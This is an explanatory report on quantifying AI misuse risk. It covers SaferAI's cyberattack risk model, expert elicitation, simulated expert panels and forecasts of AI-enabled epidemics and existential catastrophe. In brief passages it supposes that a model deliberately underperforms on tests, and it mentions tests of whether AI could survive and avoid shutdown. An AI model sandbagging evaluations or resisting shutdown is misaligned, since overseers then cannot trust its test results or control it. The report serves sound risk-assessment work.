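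The same could happen with a model and its filter. If 1 percent of the model's harmful answers take a form that the filter never catches, at least one in 10 million queries produces a harmful answer that the filter misses, ten times the claimed rate. To support the claim that the filter misses at most one harmful answer in 1,000, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 of the model's own failures without a miss. At one failure per 100,000 queries, collecting them would take 300 million queries, as many as testing the filter separately was supposed to avoid. A steered model like the one Angell and colleagues built could produce 3,000 harmful answers much sooner, but the filter's success on those is good evidence only if the released model fails in the same ways.

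## Building a risk model that runs from test scores to harm

Tests can show how often a model gives harmful answers or how many hacking exercises it solves, but a release decision depends on the damage that might follow. Analysts connect test results to damage with a risk model, a chain of estimated steps from a model's capability to real-world harm. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts at this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

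The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world without AI, which gives the no-AI comparator.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

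SaferAI defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method, and its lists of these allow 560 combinations. The team kept combinations that were realistic, common in historical records and likely to become easier with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. This left nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a state's best hackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours familiar crimes, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That argument is weakest for a model with new abilities.

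Each scenario has four factors, which multiply to give the expected loss:

Expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

AI can change each factor separately. It may attract new criminals, let existing ones attack more often, make each attack more likely to work, or increase the damage each attack does.

Splitting the factors further gives analysts questions that are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but the total omits anything they forget to ask about. For example, an expert who estimates how often gangs get into company networks can draw on experience of every way in, including ways nobody has listed. A total built from separate questions about each way in would miss the unlisted ones. SaferAI splits the chance of success finely because it is the most complex factor.

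SaferAI estimated the no-AI baseline from crime statistics and case studies, mostly from the years before criminals widely adopted AI, and had an expert review each scenario. The records are poor because criminals rarely disclose failed attacks, victims can report only the attacks they detect, and figures for the same statistic often vary widely between sources. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although only one reviewer was tested this way.

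### A worked example for ransomware

The table applies SaferAI's four factors to scenario B, the ransomware loss above $100 million, using invented numbers throughout.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Average loss per success | $10 million | $12 million | × 1.2 |
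| **Expected yearly loss** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** | **× 3.6** |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but together they multiply the expected loss by 3.6. A developer that tested only how AI affects the success of an attack would miss most of this increase.

SaferAI calculates each factor's share of an increase by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In this example, the extra attempts account for 37 percent of the increase, the higher success rate for 32 percent, the new groups for 17 percent and the larger losses for 14 percent.

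A developer can also compare safeguards without trusting the estimate of total expected loss. If monitoring held each group to six attempts a year and changed nothing else, it would cut the expected loss by a quarter, whatever the true number of groups. Blocking enough technical help to return the success rate to 2 percent would cut it by a third.

The expected loss still doesn't answer the question in scenario B, which concerns one very large loss. For that, the analyst needs the share of successful attacks that cost more than $100 million. If n is the expected number of successful attacks in a year, q is that share, and the attacks are independent, then:

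Chance of at least one such loss in a year = 1 − e^(−nq)

Without AI, the example has 20 × 5 × 0.02 = 2 successful attacks a year. If 1 percent of them cause losses above $100 million, the yearly chance of at least one such loss is 2 percent. With AI, there are six successful attacks a year, and the chance rises to 5.8 percent. But AI might also help gangs attack larger companies. If that raised the share of successful attacks with losses above $100 million to 3 percent, the yearly chance would be 16.5 percent.

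The average loss is little help in choosing between 1 and 3 percent. An average of $12 million is compatible with any share from zero to just under 12 percent, and so with a yearly chance from zero to about 51 percent.

Most of the uncertainty in the tail estimate therefore comes from the least certain number. Suppose the analysts know the number of groups, the attempts and the success rate each to within a factor of 2, but the share only to within a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the expected number of losses above $100 million is uncertain by a factor of about 13 in either direction. Knowing the other three numbers exactly would reduce that factor only to 10. A developer with a limited budget would learn more about scenario B from insurers' records of very large losses than from another hacking benchmark.

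### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product. SaferAI divides attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, or tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. If s₁ to sₖ stand for success at each of k steps, then:

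P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Suppose a gang gets into the target's network in 20 percent of attempts. Once inside, it gains administrator rights half the time. With those rights, it reaches the backups 40 percent of the time, and when it does, it encrypts the data before anyone intervenes half the time. The probability that an attempt succeeds at every step is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 percent. If an AI model raises only the first figure, to 30 percent, that probability rises to 3 percent, as in the table.

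The probability given for each step has to take success at the earlier steps into account. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, against which every step works 90 percent of the time, and half have strong defences, against which every step works 10 percent of the time. Each step then works 50 percent of the time on average, and multiplying that average across four steps gives about 6 percent. The true chance of completing all four is about 33 percent, because a gang that has completed one step is probably attacking a weak target, which raises its chance at the next step to 82 percent. An expert who answers "50 percent" for each step has ignored the earlier successes, and the final estimate will be about a fifth of the true figure.

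SaferAI organizes the calculation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity directly affects another. Benchmark scores are at the top. Arrows lead from them to the steps of the attack, the number of groups, the attempts and the damage, and from those to the total loss. When an analyst enters a new score, the whole network updates.

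Where attackers have alternatives, the network uses different rules for combining them. If a gang can try both phishing and a software flaw, and either is enough, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If the two methods have a 10 and a 15 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 23.5 percent. If trying one method rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt would alert the victim, the network represents them as a choice, and the gang can try only one.

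### Turning benchmark scores into estimates

Murray and colleagues examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team rejected most of the others because they relied on multiple-choice questions or AI scoring. It also wanted tasks that it could rank by difficulty and that the best models had not yet mastered.

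For each factor, estimators considered several tasks and estimated what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. Their estimates form a curve relating capability to the factor, such as the chance of getting into a network. When a new model appears, the developer can look up its score on the curve without asking for new estimates.

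Nine cybersecurity experts completed the scenario on ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them, covering ten factors and five tasks. Each estimate needed a range and a reason. The team also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts for all nine scenarios.

The results cover two levels of capability. The "state of the art" level reflects scores available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex, using the o3 model, solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench's detection tasks. The "saturated" level describes a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

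### Combining the estimates by simulation

The estimators gave ranges, and multiplying the ends of those ranges together gives a misleadingly wide result. In the ransomware example, suppose each of the four factors has a 90 percent range from half to double its central estimate. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $4.5 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $1.15 billion, but all four would rarely be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and again bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the expected loss is much narrower, from $18 million to $288 million.

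Monte Carlo simulation finds such a range for distributions of any shape. A computer draws one value for each factor from its distribution and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution for the expected loss. In SaferAI's version, each round picks one expert at random and takes every value from that person's estimates. This preserves links between the estimates, such as when an expert who expects more gangs also expects better attacks.

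The simulation needs a curve for each estimate. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and this mean:

Mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If an attack most likely costs $5 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $50 million, the mean cost is $11.8 million. The mean is more than double the most likely cost because the range extends much further above $5 million than below it.

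The resulting distribution covers missing knowledge about the average year but not chance. Even if every factor in the example were exactly right, the number of successful attacks would vary, falling between three and nine in about 85 percent of years. Murray and colleagues mention a nested simulation as a possible extension, with an outer loop for missing knowledge and an inner loop for chance. Scenario B needs both loops because it concerns events within a single year. A developer should therefore not present SaferAI's range for the average yearly loss as a forecast of next year's losses.

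### Results for nine kinds of attack

Total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had AI at the level of October 2025.

| Scenario | Attacker | Total risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Lone amateur | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher, through more attacks rather than better ones |
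| Stealing and selling access to networks | One to three people | Higher |
| Overloading websites with traffic | Experienced group of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | Experienced group of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | Experienced group of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
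| Espionage against a weapons maker | A leading state's top cyber unit | Lower |

The estimates were considerably higher again at the saturated level. The simulated experts often described a bottleneck, such as writing sophisticated attack code, that AI could not yet get past but would by the time it could solve every task.

No single factor explained all the increases. Unlike in the invented ransomware example, the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit how many attempts each group made.

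The two decreases are suspect. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI comparator, which can lower the mean even if the attack becomes slightly more damaging. For example, if the most likely damage rises from $5 million to $6 million but the range shrinks from $1–50 million to $3–12 million, the mean falls from $11.8 million to $6.5 million. AI then appears to reduce the damage only because the estimator expressed less uncertainty.

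Human experts and Claude also gave very different estimates in the one scenario that both completed. The experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times Claude's estimates. The other eight results use no human estimates of AI's effect, although one expert checked Claude's values for implausible answers.

For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even the comparisons need care, because the errors in Claude's ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

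The level labelled "state of the art" is also a year old. Cybench scores had risen from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to the 55 percent used in the study, and hacking ability has improved greatly since. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in AISI's Zero Energy test, a much longer task than a Cybench puzzle. That result is not a score on either benchmark, but it means the saturated level is probably now the closer guide to the best models. Saturation also limits the method, because once models solve every task, their scores and the estimated risk stop rising, however much more capable later models become.

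A developer would need to further adjust the results before applying them to a release. SaferAI compares a world without AI to one in which every attacker has unrestricted access to it. In the ransomware example, AI adds $52 million to the expected yearly loss. If safeguards prevented 60 percent of that added loss, about $21 million would remain. If attackers could already cause most of that harm with other companies' models, the new release would add even less. SaferAI leaves out safeguards because determined users could usually get around them, and new defences because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both omissions raise the estimates.

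### Bands instead of exact estimates

A coarser method avoids some of this apparent precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out the PRA for AI framework, in which assessors place each scenario in a band for likelihood and one of six bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude because nobody knows enough to give an exact probability for an unprecedented event.

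Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors using their framework work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The approach could therefore identify a scenario that SaferAI's selection would exclude for lack of precedent.

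For likelihood, the framework suggests a shorter chain than SaferAI's, according to Murray and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities were 90, 50 and 1 percent, their product would be 0.45 percent. Each probability combines many questions, and the last would cover everything from the first intrusion to the total financial loss.

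Bands can hide the effect that a developer wants to measure. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. In the ransomware example, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million is 2 percent without AI and 5.8 percent with it. Both fall in the band from 1 to 10 percent, so AI appears to make no difference. The estimate of 16.5 percent falls in the next band, although it is less than three times 5.8 percent. Multiplying bands also widens the range, so three terms that each span a factor of ten produce a result that could span a factor of 1,000.

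A developer can use both methods, first sorting a long list of scenarios into bands, then building a detailed model for the few where a threefold difference in the estimate would change the decision.

### Routes and steps that the model gets wrong

In its calculations, SaferAI assumes that attackers have only the listed routes. Analysts often allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds in a way the model does not describe. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have probably left out some routes.

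In the earlier example, phishing and a software flaw together gave a gang a 23.5 percent chance of getting in. If bribing an employee would also work 10 percent of the time, the true chance is 31 percent. Leaving out a route always makes the estimate too low. Adding a leak term raises the estimate to account for omitted routes, but someone still has to choose its size, and that choice poses the same problem as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios.

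Including an unnecessary step also lowers the estimate. If analysts include a step that attackers can skip, and give it an 80 percent chance of success, the estimated chance of a successful attack will be a fifth too low. Three such steps would cut the estimate by almost half. SaferAI tries to leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't required, though an AI system may find a way around a step that human attackers have always needed.

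### Factors that rise together

The steps within an attack depend on each other, and so do other quantities. More criminals will probably take up ransomware if it becomes more likely to succeed, but SaferAI does not model this connection directly.

The effect can be large. Suppose AI is equally likely to help gangs a lot, leading to 40 groups with a 5 percent success rate, or hardly at all, leading to 10 groups with a 1 percent success rate. The averages are 25 groups and 3 percent, as in the ransomware example, which gave an expected loss of $72 million. But because the two factors rise together, the expected loss is $192 million in the first case and $9.6 million in the second, an average of about $101 million. SaferAI draws all the values from one expert at a time, which captures some of this correlation when the experts disagree about how useful AI will be, but not the part that comes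 from each expert's own uncertainty.

Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can make a test understate the model's ability, which affects every factor in the risk estimate at once. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that this has happened, in which case the expected loss would be $300 million instead of $72 million. The overall expected loss is then $118 million, and just over half of it comes from the chance that the test was wrong. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor if they added it to their models.

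### Benchmarks in place of real attacks

Even an accurate benchmark score doesn't measure crime itself. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well a model deceives people, yet SaferAI estimated the largest increase for phishing. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to research victims and write personalized emails. Their general knowledge of AI probably influenced that estimate more than the benchmark did, so a higher score on hacking puzzles would be weak evidence that phishing had become more dangerous.

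The method also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which was not true of OpenAI's Codex. SaferAI ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and Codex solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert this into one level, the team added those ranks, which gave 113, and then added up the ranks from 1 until the next one would exceed that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team modeled Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. If the hard tasks involve the skills a gang lacks, this procedure understates the risk.

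Later evidence from real attacks could reveal such errors. One of SaferAI's models predicts that, once AI saturates BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. The increase is large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If AI saturates the benchmark and those companies see no change, the analysts should revise the model. If attacks do increase, finding the cause will be harder, because AI systems, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues therefore also propose predicting the results of controlled uplift studies before anyone runs them.

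### Losses above the fitted maximum

SaferAI uses distributions with fixed limits, which prevent impossible values such as a probability above 100 percent. Fixed limits are less natural for damage. In the PERT example, damage ranged from $1 million to $50 million, with a mean of almost $12 million. An analyst who used that curve for individual losses would calculate a zero chance of scenario B, because the simulation could never draw a value above $50 million.

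SaferAI applies its curves to the average damage per attack, so a single attack could cost more than the maximum. But rare disasters can also raise the average. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost $20 billion, such attacks would add $20 million to the average. With six successful attacks a year, one that large would happen about once in 167 years, and experts working from recent records would probably not have seen one. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates total risk where losses have such a long tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

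SaferAI's ransomware models would be a poor source for scenario B in any case. One covers companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, so a $100 million loss would be at least twice their yearly revenue. The other covers companies with yearly revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and shows only a slight increase in the number of gangs that attack them. That slight increase is weak evidence that AI would leave the share of very large losses unchanged, because Claude's narrow ranges probably lowered the estimates for that scenario.

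A separate model of the tail extrapolates from past large losses to larger ones. Suppose 20 percent of successful attacks cost more than $10 million. If losses ten times larger are 20 times rarer, 1 percent of attacks exceed $100 million, and the yearly chance of such a loss in the AI case is the 5.8 percent calculated earlier. If they are 100 times rarer, only 0.2 percent of attacks exceed $100 million, and the chance is 1.2 percent. Distinguishing these two patterns requires records of many large losses. If there are too few, the developer has to ask experts how quickly large losses become rarer as they grow, and whether AI would change that.

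## Asking experts for probabilities of events that have never happened

Nobody has observed how often criminals using an unreleased model cause ransomware losses above $100 million, but insurers know how large past losses were, and investigators know where most attacks stall. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such knowledge into probabilities. The structure matters because people estimating unfamiliar probabilities tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay too close to the first number they hear and defer to senior colleagues.

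### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI produced its estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). IDEA is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds.

First, each expert studies the evidence and makes estimates alone, so the first or loudest speaker can't set a number that everyone else adjusts. The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons, which helps most when they have read the question differently or when one of them knows something the others don't. Next, they estimate again in private, so they can change their minds or stick to their first estimates without the group watching. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for using Delphi rounds, which they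 say reduce conformity and deference to status and remove disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions. Finally, the organizers combine the second-round estimates. This partly cancels out individual errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove an error that all the experts share.

For each quantity, an expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
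3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the two ends of the range first discourages people from choosing a number and adding a small margin on either side. The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Many people asked for a 90 percent range give one that is too narrow, so IDEA lets them choose the range and then say how confident they are that it contains the true value.

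The answer to the fourth question can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose two experts both put the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million between 1 and 10 percent, but one is 90 percent confident in that range and the other only 50 percent. If their uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the second expert's 90 percent range runs from about 0.2 percent to over 50 percent. An organizer who recorded only the two ends of the range would treat the experts as equally sure.

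Murray and colleagues gave the experts forecasting advice, records of similar cases and short calibration exercises to help them estimate how each level of AI ability would change an attack. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons.

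The procedure takes a lot of work. Each expert had to supply 400 numbers (four for each of 50 estimates, in each of two rounds) and written reasons. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. To save time, SaferAI did not ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

### How SaferAI's experts answered

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those who accepted may differ from those who declined, for example by being more interested in AI or more worried about it. In a group of nine, one extreme answer can also dominate the average. If eight experts expect 10 new gangs and the ninth expects 500, the mean is about 64, which is far from every expert's estimate.

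Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they measured how far each best guess was from the group's mean and how wide its range was, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave the widest ranges where she was furthest from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

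A low correlation is a reason to ask an expert for her evidence, but it doesn't prove that she is overconfident. Someone who has worked on a ransomware investigation may have good reason to give a narrow range far from everyone else's. The correlation also doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminals or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while the number of attacks has no fixed upper limit. The experts may also have been unsure what solving the hardest hacking exercises would mean for real crime.

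Two experts gave answers that suggest inattention. One gave an estimate a third as large as the no-AI comparison figure for the same question, apparently without taking that comparison figure into account. The other gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Organizers can easily find such answers while the panel is still working and ask the experts whether they meant them.

### Language models as substitute experts

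SaferAI used Claude to simulate five experts, including a specialist whose job was attacking companies' networks to test their defences. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

Errors in quantities compound when analysts multiply the factors of a risk model. If the estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 70 percent too low, the expected loss would come out at less than 3 percent of the correct figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), even if experts agreed closely on the probabilities.

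The five simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five came from one model and may share its mistakes. They sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one, even though the instructions said that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made this mistake less often, possibly because they saw all the tasks side by side.

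Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when they worked from two different benchmarks of similar skills. Estimates can be this consistent and still all be too low. In an earlier test against two groups of human experts, the simulated estimates closely matched those of only one group. A developer can reasonably use a language model to draft questions or find contradictions in a panel's answers, but has little basis yet for replacing the panel's numerical estimates with the model's.

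### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

There is much less data on biological attacks than on ransomware. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, and that companies and governments had taken certain precautions.

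| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the first kind of safeguard, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their refusals. Under the second, the law would require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase in the median forecast. The developer of an open-weight model could not rely on the first kind, and screening by synthesis companies is outside any AI developer's control.

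An expert's overall forecast for an event has to equal the average of her forecasts with and without a given condition, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is.

Suppose one expert put the risk at 0.3 percent overall and at 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. She could then have given AI at most a 20 percent chance of matching them in time, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent. Most participants did expect AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. To be consistent, the expert should then have raised her overall forecast to 1.5 percent, unless she had also learned something reassuring.

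*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate a similar proportional increase. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent if AI allowed another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. The two results provide only limited support for each other because they concern different events and people who study this small field may rely on the same few facts.

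### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

Researchers could later compare biological forecasts with a result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 people predicted how many novices would complete all three central tasks in the 153-person laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
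|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, possibly because experts forget how hard a procedure is for beginners. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so a developer should not conclude that general forecasters are always better.

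The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, counting both laboratory accidents and attacks. Their median was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. The two panels had different members, and AI companies' safeguards may have improved in the meantime. Still, the repeated 0.3 percent may mean that people react more strongly to a hypothetical ability than to the same ability once it exists.

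After three months, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When they imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7 percent. They therefore thought a fivefold improvement in novices' success would raise the overall risk to roughly double their first estimate. The increase may be modest partly because helping novices doesn't make accidents in professional laboratories more likely.

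The median of 0.3 percent does not show how widely the forecasts varied. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent (1 in 20,000) or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. The panel's forecasts could therefore settle a decision only if the developer's break-even probability were well outside that range. The range was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues think that both the trial result and seeing other people's forecasts contributed. The trial result is a reason to trust the narrower range more, but seeing other forecasts may simply have led people to conform, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

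### A Delphi study with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts, in three rounds in late 2025, to assess 24 types of AI risk over the following five years. For each type, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

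The experts gave probabilities for two futures. If governments and organizations continued as they were, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions, the average exceeded 5 percent for all 24 risks and 10 percent for five of them.

These percentages are far higher than the biological forecasts, partly because they cover five years instead of one and include many more kinds of harm. They are also means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. A mean can be high even when almost every expert considers the event very unlikely. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and the tenth says 50 percent, the median is 0.1 percent but the mean is about 5 percent.

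The 21.5 percent figure has a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, which describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Adding more experts would narrow the interval even if they disagreed just as much, and the interval could exclude the true probability. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages summarize the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

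The wording of the severity scale also affects the results. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its categories may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be worse than a $100 billion loss, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. In their summary of the scale, "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start above $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no obvious category. Several experts said their ratings for the welfare of AI systems reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk.

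Adding or multiplying the 24 answers to get a total would be a further mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Treating the risks as independent would turn a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from each into a 71 percent chance of at least one within five years. Organizers who want the total probability have to ask experts for it directly. If an expert's total is lower than her answer for a single risk, they have to ask her to explain the contradiction.

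This study is most useful in a release decision for choosing which risks to examine. It does not estimate how much a single model would increase those risks.

### The gap between concerned and skeptical forecasters

Disagreement is widest over the survival of humanity. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

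The size of this gap partly reflects how the organizers chose the participants. In 2023, they recruited 11 people for each group because the two camps disagreed. The concerned group consisted of specialists, many of whom the organizers found through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The 250-fold difference is between these two selected groups, and estimates from a random sample of AI researchers might be distributed quite differently.

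The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, the concerned group's median forecast was 20 percent, still about 170 times the skeptics' median of 0.12 percent. Outside events contributed to even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

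Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would discover by 2030 that AI systems could survive and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

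The groups disagreed about which past events are relevant. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly. Lohn notes that the concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The medians were much closer for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about when a bad outcome would happen and how bad it would be.

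Averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent gives about 10 percent, while their geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.5 percent. Neither number represents either group's view, and the answer would depend on the choice of average. A developer with a panel this divided should report both groups' estimates and see whether they lead to different decisions. It also needs to know how much evidence supports each estimate, because someone with strong evidence and someone with almost none can both say 25 percent.

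### Track records and the lack of feedback

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from a 2022 tournament with the outcomes of 38 short-term questions. Participants underestimated AI progress, including scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

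In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices much more than it did, though superforecasters came closest. Forecasts of AI's test scores have tended to be too low, but this result suggests that forecasts of its practical effects may be too high. A developer therefore can't correct a panel's estimates by raising or lowering all of them.

Forecasters of rare events get very little feedback on either error. Suppose one forecaster says that an epidemic has a 0.3 percent chance each year, another says 1.5 percent, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. A year without an epidemic is 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or 1.012, times as likely if the first forecaster is right, so it raises the observer's confidence in her from 50 to only 50.3 percent. Ten such years would raise it to 53 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 240 years. An epidemic in the first year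 would instead raise the observer's confidence in the second forecaster to 83 percent, but too late to help prevent that epidemic.

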